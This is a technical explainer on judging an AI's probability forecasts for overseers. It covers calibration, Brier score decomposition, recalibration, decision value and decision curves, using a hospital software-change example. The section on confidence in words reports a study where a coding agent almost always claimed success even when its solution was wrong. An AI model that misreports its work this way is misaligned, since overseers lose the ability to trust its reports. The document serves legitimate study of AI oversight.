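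Chance will move some points off the diagonal even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) adds "consistency bars" to show how far each observed frequency is likely to stray if the forecasts are reliable. If 0.04 were the right probability for the group of 300, the group would contain between 6 and 19 harmful changes about 95% of the time. It actually contains 30, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess.

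Many AIs give hundreds of different probabilities, which somebody has to group into bins to draw a reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. An overseer who receives a single diagram from an AI's developer should ask to see it with other bins.

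### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score measures forecast quality in a single number. If N is the number of cases, p the forecast for a case, and y its outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the score is

B = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²,

where Σ means the sum over all cases. A forecast of 0.20 adds 0.04 to the sum if the change is harmless and 0.64 if it is harmful. Perfect forecasts score 0, and an AI that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

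Exaggerating worsens an AI's expected Brier score. If its best estimate of an event's probability is q but it states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

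The score is difficult to interpret alone because rare events make it look good. An AI that gave every change the base rate of 0.10 would score 0.09 without distinguishing between any of them. Murphy dealt with this in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) by splitting the score into three terms:

B = REL − RES + UNC.

Number the groups k = 1, 2 and so on. Let n be the number of cases in group k, P the forecast for that group, f its observed frequency of harm, and b the base rate over all N cases. Then

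REL = Σ (n/N)(P − f)²,

RES = Σ (n/N)(f − b)²,

UNC = b(1 − b),

where the sums now run over the groups. REL is the reliability term, the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency. Despite its name, a lower value is better, and perfect calibration gives 0. RES is the resolution term, the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, and a higher value is better. UNC is the uncertainty term. It depends only on how common harm is, so no AI can change it.

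The formula follows from the scores within each group. A fraction f of the cases in a group have the outcome 1, so the group's average score is f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P². This simplifies to (P − f)² + f(1 − f). The average of (P − f)² over all the cases is REL, and the average of f(1 − f) is UNC − RES.

For the software changes, the terms are:

| Observed frequency | Share of changes | Contribution to resolution | Contribution to reliability term, new AI |
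|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.08² = 0.0032 | 0.50 × 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 × 0.06² = 0.0011 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.10² = 0.0015 | 0.15 × 0.08² = 0.0010 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.50² = 0.0125 | 0.05 × 0.25² = 0.0031 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.0172 | 0.0052 |

The last column's total comes from the unrounded figures. Uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The old AI has a reliability term of 0, so its Brier score is 0 − 0.0172 + 0.09 = 0.0728. The new AI has the same resolution, but its Brier score is 0.0780.

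Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms by comparing three scores. Reliability is the score of the forecasts as issued minus their score after recalibration, and resolution is the score of a reference forecast minus the recalibrated score. The usual reference is the base rate, which Siegert argues is often too easy to beat. For a set of European summer temperature forecasts, a reference based on the previous year's temperature cut the measured resolution almost in half. Similarly, if one team's changes are known to fail more often than another's, each team's failure rate would be a fairer reference than the overall rate. The AI would then get no credit for reflecting the known difference between teams.

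### A small error near a threshold

The new AI's Brier score is only 7% worse than the old one's, but it raises the hospital's total cost from 700 to 1,000 units, which is no better than holding every change without any AI. The hospital's threshold is 0.05, so its overseer now releases the 300 changes marked 0.04, which they used to hold. Holding them cost 300 units, while releasing them costs 600 because 30 are harmful.

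The cost at the test site stays at 190. Each group is on the same side of the site's 0.5 threshold as before, so the overseer there still holds 50 changes and releases 70 harmful ones.

In this example, stating 0.85 instead of 0.60 accounts for about 60% of the reliability term but changes neither overseer's decision. All the harm comes from stating 0.04 instead of 0.10, which accounts for about a fifth of the term. The hospital's threshold lies between those two numbers, so this error changes its decision. An overseer should therefore check the bins on either side of their own threshold first.

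Once the hospital has the record, its overseer can correct the forecasts by reading 0.04 as 0.10 and relabeling the other groups in the same way, which brings the cost back to 700. The overseer could instead keep the forecasts and lower the cutoff to, say, 0.02. For a single yes-or-no decision, the two corrections have the same effect.

### Why recalibration cannot add resolution

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a better one, using only the stated probability. Two changes with the same forecast therefore get the same new forecast, even if one is much riskier. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, state as a general rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability but never improve resolution.

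If the AI had given 0.04 to all 800 changes in the two safest groups, recalibration would correct the forecast to 0.05, because 40 of them are harmful. That is exactly the hospital's threshold, so its total cost would be 1,000 whether it held or released those changes. The corrected forecast would be accurate but worthless to the hospital, because the AI would no longer separate the 500 changes with a 2% risk from the 300 with a 10% risk. Resolution would fall only slightly, from 0.0172 to 0.0160, but the hospital would lose its entire saving of 300 units.

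Recalibration can also reduce resolution, the AI's ability to tell cases apart. In the extreme case, replacing every forecast with the base rate removes it entirely. A correction preserves resolution if it gives every distinct forecast a distinct new value, but can lose some if it merges forecasts. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates recalibration methods by the change in the overall Brier score, which would rise if a method lost more in resolution than it gained in reliability.

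### Binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The simplest recalibration method is binning. The overseer groups past forecasts into bins by probability and replaces each new forecast with how often the event occurred in its bin. This works well when the AI uses only a few probabilities. When it uses many, the overseer has to choose the bins and loses any distinction between forecasts in the same bin.

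Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B. In the version that *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses, the forecast p is first converted to its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The new forecast is

1 / (1 + e^−(Az + B)).

A value of A below 1 makes extreme forecasts less extreme, and B moves all the forecasts up or down. For the new AI's record, the best fit is about A = 0.64 and B = −0.39, which changes forecasts of 0.01, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.85 to 0.035, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.67. None of the corrected forecasts exactly matches the observed frequency, but every group is now on the right side of both overseers' thresholds, so the hospital's cost is 700 again.

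Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower risk. It sorts past cases by forecast and merges neighboring groups whenever the group with the lower forecast has the higher observed frequency. If 20 of 100 changes with a forecast of 0.3 were harmful, but only 10 of 100 with a forecast of 0.4, the method would give all 200 a probability of 0.15. Dimitriadis and colleagues use it to choose the bins for their reliability diagrams. In Niamey, it gave a probability of 0.125 to every European Centre forecast between about 0.17 and 0.38, and 0.481 to every one between about 0.40 and 0.81.

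Because isotonic regression is flexible, it can fit chance patterns when data are scarce. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared it with Platt scaling on eight prediction problems, using between 32 and 8,192 past cases. Platt scaling did better when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. Neither method much improved models that were already well calibrated, and both made them worse when there were few cases.

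Isotonic regression did less well in later work by Berta and colleagues, who ran nearly 2,000 experiments on data tables and images. On average, Platt scaling and two methods that fit similar smooth curves worked best for yes-or-no predictions, and binning often made the forecasts worse. But these experiments did not include language models. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested language models that classified conflict events in West Africa. Isotonic regression cut the Brier score by an average of 27.7% in Cameroon and 17.2% in Nigeria, while temperature scaling, which is roughly Platt scaling without B, made almost no difference. This may be because a method without B cannot correct forecasts that are all too high or all too low.

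No method is always best, so the overseer should try more than one and compare them on cases not used to fit them. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a decomposition calculated from a sample overstates what recalibration could achieve.

A correction can also fail when the cases change. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested corrections for language models' forecasts on 3,208 new questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. The standard methods made calibration worse, but a more elaborate method, which trained a small language model to make the corrections, still worked. An overseer who starts using an AI on a new kind of software should therefore not assume that the old correction still applies.

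### How many cases the overseer needs

An overseer needs more cases when a group's frequency is closer to the threshold. For a frequency f observed in a group of n cases, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), which measures the likely size of the chance error in f. As a rough rule, the overseer can be fairly confident which side the group is on if f is at least two standard errors from the threshold.

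| Observed frequency | Cases | Standard error | Nearest threshold | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.006 | Hospital, 0.05 | 4.8 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 0.017 | Hospital, 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 0.033 | Hospital, 0.05 | 4.6 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 0.069 | Test site, 0.5 | 1.4 |

The record of 1,000 changes is enough for the hospital. The hospital would need about 140 cases in the 0.10 group to reach two standard errors, and a record of about 480 changes would normally include that many. The test site has weaker evidence, because its decision to hold the riskiest changes rests on only 50 cases. It would need about 96, and since the AI puts only one change in twenty in that group, that would take a record of about 1,900 changes.

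The test site has less reason to wait than the hospital. If the true frequency in its riskiest group were 0.45 instead of 0.60, holding those 50 changes would cost 50 units and releasing them would cost 45, so holding them by mistake would cost the site 5 units. At the hospital, wrongly releasing the 300 changes at 0.10 costs 300 units.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

An overseer who holds back a change may never find out whether it would have done harm. The record of outcomes then covers only the released changes, a problem known as selective labels.

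Errors that lead the hospital to hold a change are harder to detect than errors that lead it to release one, because held changes have no recorded outcomes. When the new AI gave 0.04 to changes with a true risk of 0.10, the hospital released them and the damage exposed the mistake. Suppose the AI had instead given 0.08 to the 500 changes with a true risk of 0.02. The hospital would have held every change, at a cost of 1,000 instead of 700, and its record would not have shown the error.

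The overseer's own judgment can distort the record too. Suppose an engineer reads the 300 changes at 0.10 and releases the 200 that look safe, of which 8 turn out to be harmful. The recorded harm rate for changes the AI had marked 0.10 would then be 4%. An overseer who lowered the forecast to 0.04 to match would start releasing these changes unread, although their risk when released unread is still 10%. Each release would cost the hospital 2 units on average, twice the cost of a hold.

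Checking a change reveals its outcome, so an overseer who checks regularly has a fuller record. If no check is available, the overseer could release a random sample of the changes they would normally hold. Suppose the hospital released 60 of the 500 changes marked 0.08. If the true risk was 0.08, the hospital would lose about 36 units more than by holding them, and there would be only about a 4% chance of finding no more than one harmful change among the 60. Finding one or none would therefore be good evidence that the forecast was too high, and correcting it could save 300 units on every 1,000 changes.

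A hospital may be unwilling to run such an experiment at all. It could instead use the record of the test site, which releases every change to which the AI gives a probability of harm up to 0.20 and observes the outcomes. This works only if the hospital and the test site deploy similar changes and define "harmful" the same way.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

An AI can be perfectly calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a particular kind of case. Suppose that, of the 500 changes the AI gave a 0.02 probability of harm, 100 affect the hospital's login system and 8 of those are harmful. Only 2 of the other 400 are harmful. The overall rate of harm is still 0.02, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. But releasing the login changes would cost the hospital 160 units, while holding them would cost 100.

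CAWCR warns that pooling different kinds of cases can hide such variations and bias the results towards the most common kind. It recommends testing similar cases separately, provided each set is large enough. The login changes, for example, have an observed frequency of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.027, which is only about one standard error above the hospital's threshold. The overseer would need more than 300 login changes to be fairly confident that the true frequency is above the threshold. Testing dozens of subgroups would also turn up some that look bad by chance, so it makes sense to start with those that already give reason for concern.

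### Confidence in words

Many AI systems express confidence in words instead of numbers. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that language models convey confidence both through explicit scores and through their phrasing. A phrase such as "this change looks safe" has no fixed probability, but the overseer can group all the changes it was used for into one bin and count how many were harmful. If the AI has used the phrase for 800 changes and 40 were harmful, the phrase has so far corresponded to a 5% risk of harm.

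This helps only if the AI's wording varies with the risk. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an AI agent on tasks in business-management software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was the best available, adequate or wrong. It got clear error messages when its code failed but little feedback when it broke a business policy. If an AI describes every result as a success, its wording has no resolution, so the overseer can infer only the base rate from it.

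### How well language models are calibrated

Several studies have asked language models for numerical probabilities and compared them with outcomes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the software example. It had AI agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked another agent built on the same model to review each solution and estimate the probability that it was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of solving open mathematical conjectures, 87 of which were included in the main analysis. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed.

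| Model | Event | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software solution is correct | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software solution is correct | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software solution is correct | 61% | 27% |
| A frontier model | Model solves the conjecture | 62% | 10% |
| Claude | Cancer trial is completed | 66% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cancer trial is completed | 71% | 75% |

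The models' forecasts were far too optimistic about work done by models of the same kind, but slightly too pessimistic about the cancer trials. An overseer therefore cannot correct every forecast by subtracting a standard amount for overconfidence.

Averages like these show only one kind of miscalibration, and they give no information about resolution. For the conjectures, the results by probability band allow a fuller analysis:

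| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Calculated from the bands, the reliability term is about 0.267, resolution 0.010 and uncertainty 0.093. Almost all of the avoidable error is therefore miscalibration. Replacing the forecasts in each band with the band's observed solve rate would lower the score to about 0.083, which is about 11% better than giving every conjecture the base rate. That improvement depends heavily on the 0.80–0.89 band, where the model solved 3 of 8, so a new set of conjectures could easily give a different result.

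The software reviewers' probabilities contained much less useful information for recalibration to recover. Their AUC for telling correct solutions from wrong ones was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, where 0.5 is guessing. Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across the bins, from 0.42 to 0.01. But a reviewer that gave every solution a 35% chance would also have almost no calibration error. After the correction, an overseer would know how often the solutions fail but would still know little about which ones are likely to fail.

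When Kaddour and colleagues told the AI reviewers to look for bugs before giving a probability, AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but GPT-5.2-Codex did not improve. Recalibration could not have produced these gains, because it only adjusts the existing probabilities, without another review of the code. With only 100 tasks, the gains could still be due to chance. The bug-hunting reviews also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the standard ones.

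Smaller models have the same problem when they write code. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured confidence from the probabilities that four open models gave to each piece of text they generated. On one set of programming tasks, the model CodeLlama was right only 6.5% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.856. Platt scaling cut this to 0.061, the same score as always forecasting the base rate of 6.5%.

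Recalibration was more useful for the cancer trials. DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of them, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the base rate every time. Platt scaling lowered its score to 0.148, so the extreme answers did contain useful information. However, over six runs on 150 of the trials, DeepSeek's forecast switched between 0 and 100% for about a fifth of them, whereas the other models' forecasts typically varied by about 2 percentage points. The models may also remember outcomes from their training data, which is the leakage the study audits, so the scores may overstate how well they would predict trials still under way.

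*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. An overseer should therefore retest calibration after an update instead of assuming that it has improved.

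A low Brier score, which the study treats as a sign of good calibration, also depends on how many questions a model gets right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and its score was 28% better than the 0.143 it would have scored by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, about half the 0.208 that stating 70.5% every time would have scored. The two Brier scores are almost the same, but the volunteer was better than Gemini at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. One volunteer is not much evidence about people in general.

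## Working out what the advice is worth

With calibrated probabilities and the right threshold, the hospital's overseer saves 300 units on every 1,000 changes, while the test site's overseer saves only 10. The test site had much less to save, so these figures alone do not show how well the AI serves either overseer. Relative value divides each saving by the saving that perfect forecasts would bring, which puts both on one scale.

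### Three expenses

Richardson derives relative value from what the user would spend in three situations. Without forecasts, the user can always take the precaution, which costs C per case, or never take it, which costs bL per case on average, where b is the base rate. The user chooses whichever is cheaper. With perfect forecasts, the user pays C only when the event is coming, or bC per case on average. The expense with real forecasts normally lies between the expense without forecasts and the expense with perfect ones.

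| | Average cost per case | Hospital, 1,000 changes | Test site, 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy | C or bL, whichever is smaller | 1,000 | 200 |
| The AI's forecasts | Depends on the AI | 700 | 190 |
| Perfect forecasts | bC | 100 | 100 |

Relative value is then

V = (cost of best fixed policy − cost with forecasts) / (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect forecasts).

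The cost-loss ratio is 300/900, or 0.33, for the hospital and 10/100, or 0.10, for the test site. An overseer whose ratio is above 0.6 gets no value from this AI. Its highest forecast is 0.60, so that overseer would release every change with or without it. An overseer whose ratio is below 0.02 also gets no value, because they would hold every change.

V can also be negative, in which case the user would spend less by ignoring the forecasts and following the best fixed policy (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001, *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*).

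V is a share, so it leaves out the size of the saving and the price of the AI. If the AI cost 20 units per 1,000 changes, it would still be a bargain for the hospital, but the test site would lose money by using it.

### Where the value peaks

For yes-or-no advice, V depends on two measures of forecast quality. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful changes that the AI says to hold. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless changes that it says to hold. A user who always defers pays C for every hold and L for every harmful change the AI misses, so the average cost per case is

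[bH + (1 − b)F]C + b(1 − H)L.

Write α for the user's ratio C/L. Putting this cost into the formula for V gives

V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − α)/α] when α is at or below b, and

V = H − F × [(1 − b)/b] × [α/(1 − α)] when α is at or above b.

The first expression rises as α increases and the second falls. They meet at α = b, where both equal H − F, so yes-or-no advice has its highest relative value for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. For that user the two fixed policies cost the same, and neither is a good default. The further a user's ratio is from the base rate, the closer one of the fixed policies comes to being right every time.

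V is positive only for users whose ratio lies between the event's frequency after a "no" and its frequency after a "yes". Users with a ratio above that range should not act even after a "yes", and users with a ratio below it should act even after a "no", so neither group gains by deferring.

Suppose, as before, that the AI recommends holding a change only when its forecast is above 0.5. Its hit rate is then 0.30 and its false alarm rate is 20/900, or 0.022, so V peaks at 0.28. Harmful changes make up 7.4% of those it recommends releasing and 60% of those it recommends holding, so deferring benefits only overseers with ratios between 0.074 and 0.60. The table compares always deferring with applying your own threshold to the forecasts.

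| Cost-loss ratio | V from always deferring | V from own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −1.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 (hospital) | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 (test site) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | −0.17 | 0 |

A value curve plots V against the cost-loss ratio. Richardson draws two for European Centre forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast had a peak value of about 0.4, for users with ratios near 0.3, and no value for ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the Centre's ensemble, which runs the weather model many times from slightly different starting points, were worth more to every user and had value over a wider range of ratios.

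The value curve for probabilities usually assumes that each user has picked the best possible cutoff. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, object that users must choose before the event, so the curve overstates what they can expect. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* calls the curve "potential value" and contrasts it with the actual value a user gets by setting a cutoff from past cases and applying it to new ones. For example, the miscalibrated AI in the previous section has a potential value of 0.33 to the hospital, but an overseer who took its probabilities at face value would get 0. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by correcting their forecasts with data from February 1999 and measuring their value from April to June.

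### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known example of inaccurate but valuable forecasts is from 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day from March to May, Finley had stated whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the totals:

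| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The monthly figures add up to these totals, except that Murphy's table mistakenly gives the number of forecasts for March as 774. The two parts for March, 43 and 728, add up to 771, and only 771 fits the overall total.

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

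Yet the forecasts were valuable to many users. A tornado followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.85% of the "no tornado" ones, so any user with a cost-loss ratio between 0.0085 and 0.28 would have gained by following them. For a user with the hospital's costs, 1 unit for a precaution and 20 for a loss, never taking the precaution would have cost 1,020 units over the three months and always taking it 2,803. Following Finley's forecasts would have cost 560, with 100 for precautions and 460 for the 23 tornadoes he missed. Following perfect forecasts would have cost 51, which is 969 less than never taking the precaution. Finley's forecasts would have saved 460 of those 969 units, so V is 0.47.

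A user with the test site's ratio of 0.5 would have spent 146 units by following his forecasts and 102 by ignoring them. At that ratio, the more accurate forecaster is worth more to the user, but at a low ratio the less accurate one can be worth more. The hospital's overseer, making the best use of the AI's forecasts, holds 410 harmless changes and makes the right decision only 58% of the time. Releasing every change would be right 90% of the time but would cost 2,000 units instead of 700.

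These calculations count every tornado in a district as a loss to the user, which might be reasonable for an organisation responsible for the whole district. A single farm was far less likely to be hit, so a farmer would have needed a much lower ratio to benefit from the forecasts. Finley also called the tornado reports incomplete, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

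The philosopher C. S. Peirce answered Finley in November 1884 with the measure H − F. He treated Finley's results as a mix of infallible forecasts and random guesses, and H − F is the share that would have to be infallible. For Finley, that share is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. This is also the peak of Finley's value curve, because a user whose ratio equals the base rate gets the full possible benefit from infallible forecasts and none from random guesses. Later meteorologists rediscovered the measure, and CAWCR calls it the Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

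### The Brier score as an average over users

A value curve shows a different value for each user's cost-loss ratio, but a developer often wants one number. The Brier score is an average of costs over a population of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and who all stand to lose the same amount, L.

Suppose the AI gives a change a 0.20 probability of harm. Users with ratios below 0.20 hold it and the others release it. If the change is harmless, each user who held it has wasted αL. The total over all ratios from 0 to 0.20 is 0.20²/2, or 0.02, in units of L. If the change is harmful, each user who released it has lost L instead of αL, a waste of (1 − α)L. The total over all ratios from 0.20 to 1 is 0.80²/2, or 0.32. These totals are half of what the forecast adds to the Brier score in the two cases, 0.04 and 0.64.

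The Brier skill score compares an AI's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − (AI's Brier score / base-rate Brier score).

The factor of one half cancels, so the skill score is these users' total saving divided by their total saving with perfect forecasts. For the running example it is 1 − 0.0728/0.09, or 0.19. Richardson credits the result to a 1966 paper by Murphy.

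Few groups of users are spread so evenly. Half of the imaginary users have ratios above 0.5, but the measured ratios that Richardson collected all lie between 0.01 and 0.125. If the AI's users were spread evenly over that narrower range, their overall value would be 0.38, twice the Brier skill score. The score is lower because it gives most weight to forecasts that are less useful to these users. About 73% of the AI's resolution comes from the 50 changes at 0.60, which the hospital would hold anyway. All of the hospital's saving comes from the 500 changes at 0.02, which account for only 19% of the resolution.

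The mismatch is worse for rare events. Richardson examined forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. The forecasts' value peaked at about 0.6 for users with low ratios, even though their Brier skill score of 0.06 suggested they were nearly useless. A skill score based on AUC was 0.65. Richardson suggests treating the Brier skill score as a rough lower bound on value and the AUC-based score as a rough upper bound, given that most users have low ratios. Individual users can fall outside these bounds, as the test site does. It gets a value of 0.10 from the AI, about half its Brier skill score.

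The choice of average can also change what a developer builds. In an idealised study, Richardson found that running the weather model more than about 30 to 50 times added little to the Brier skill score. When he gave more weight to users with low ratios and considered an event with a 1% base rate, the benefits continued up to several hundred runs. These users need to distinguish a 1% probability from a 3% one, which a small set of runs cannot do.

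Another common score, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened. Flores and colleagues show that this amounts to weighting the cost at each ratio c by 1/[c(1 − c)], so ratios near 0 and 1 count most. Log loss therefore suits users with low ratios better than the Brier score does, but it also gives extra weight to ratios near 1, which few users are likely to have.

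### Equal resolution, opposite rankings

Calibration and resolution together do not determine which of two AIs a particular user should prefer. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, construct two perfectly calibrated systems for classifying cases with a base rate of 0.5. System A gives one sixth of the cases a probability of 0 of being positive, another sixth a probability of 1, and the remaining two thirds a probability of 0.5. System B gives half of the cases a probability of 0.211 and the other half 0.789. Both have a resolution of 1/12, so their Brier scores are the same.

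Hegeman and colleagues compare usefulness by adding up the savings relative to never acting. If a case has probability q and the user's threshold is t, acting costs t and avoids an expected loss of q, both in units of L. The user therefore saves q − t when q is above t, and nothing otherwise.

| Threshold | Saving, A | Saving, B | Relative value, A | Relative value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.292 | 0.269 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
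| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.144 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Without forecasts, a user with a threshold of 0.25 would act on every case, so forecasts help them by identifying cases that are safe to leave alone. System A identifies a sixth of the cases as certainly safe. System B identifies half, but their risk is 0.211, only just below the threshold, so leaving them alone has little benefit. For a user with a threshold of 0.50, two thirds of System A's forecasts are no help, while every forecast from System B favours either acting or not acting.

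System B is better for thresholds between about 0.32 and 0.68, and System A is better for thresholds outside that range.

### When one forecaster is better for everybody

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved the conditions under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible user. For calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the better forecaster's probabilities must be a "mean-preserving spread" of the other's. Both sets of probabilities average to the base rate, but the better forecaster's are spread further towards 0 and 1, as if that forecaster had taken each group of cases the other gave the same probability and split it into safer and riskier ones.

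In terms of savings, with w for the share of cases that get forecast q, the condition is that

Σ w × max(q − t, 0)

must be at least as large for the better forecaster at every threshold t from 0 to 1. An overseer can check this by plotting both sums. If one curve never falls below the other, its forecaster is at least as good for everybody. If the curves cross, as those of Systems A and B do, different users should choose different forecasters. Because the curves are straight between forecast values, the overseer only has to compare them at the probabilities that the two forecasters actually use.

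The AI in the running example meets the condition when compared with the previous section's merged version, which put the 800 safest changes into one group, so no user could do better with the merged version. Blackwell's result also covers decisions with more than two options, so it still applies when the overseer can check a change before deciding.

Zhu and colleagues compared an ensemble of 14 runs of a weather model with a single, more detailed run that took about as much computing. One day ahead, the value curves crossed. The single run was worth more to users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the ensemble was worth more to most others. From five days ahead, the ensemble was worth more to virtually all users.

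Hegeman and colleagues applied the condition to people as well as to an AI. They had 300 novices judge whether white blood cells were cancerous, then recalibrated the novices' probabilities and those of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. The AI's curve was far above the novices' at intermediate thresholds, so its information was more useful however much worse one error is than the other. They compared the curves by eye and did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Such a test matters little for a gap that wide, but it would matter when comparing two similar AIs.

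### Decision curve analysis

Medical researchers use a close relative of the value curve called decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It measures the net benefit of a model at a threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t).

A true positive is a treated patient who has the disease, a false positive is a treated patient who is healthy, and N is the number of patients. The factor t/(1 − t) weights needless treatments against useful ones. At a threshold of 0.05 it is 1/19, so 19 needless treatments cancel out one useful treatment.

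For the hospital's software, holding the 500 riskier changes gives 90 true positives and 410 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.0684. Holding everything gives 0.0526. The difference of 0.0158 is equivalent to catching about 16 more harmful changes per 1,000 without any more needless holds. Each of these is worth 19 units to the hospital, giving the same saving of 300 as before. Dividing 0.0158 by 0.0474, the improvement that perfect forecasts would bring, gives the relative value of 0.33. The two methods therefore rank AIs identically for any one user. Net benefit preserves the size of the gain, so it helps in deciding whether a tool is worth its price, while relative value shows how much room for improvement remains.

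Decision curves led to a well-known criticism of the Brier score, that it averages over thresholds no doctor would consider. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued this in 2017 and preferred to compare net benefit at a few realistic thresholds, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. However, users of decision curves generally don't average net benefit across thresholds, so when two models' curves cross within the realistic range, the method doesn't show which model is better overall.

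Flores and colleagues address both problems by proposing to average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. Their version of the Brier score first raises every forecast below a to a and lowers every forecast above b to b. This doesn't change the decisions of users in the range, who would treat a forecast of 0.001 the same as a forecast of a. The method then subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment, and divides by b − a. When Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 comparisons with this score, its rankings closely matched those of net benefit at 5%.

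The AI with the higher average saving can still be the wrong choice for a given user. System B has a slightly higher average saving than System A across thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, but a user whose threshold is 0.25 would be better off with A. The average is most appropriate when an organisation has to choose an AI now and its overseers will know their own thresholds when they use it.

The method also assumes that the loss from a missed case is fixed and that only the cost of a needless action varies. This suits patients who agree on the value of survival but disagree about the side effects of treatment. It works less well for a hospital that knows the cost of a hold but is unsure how much damage a harmful change would do.

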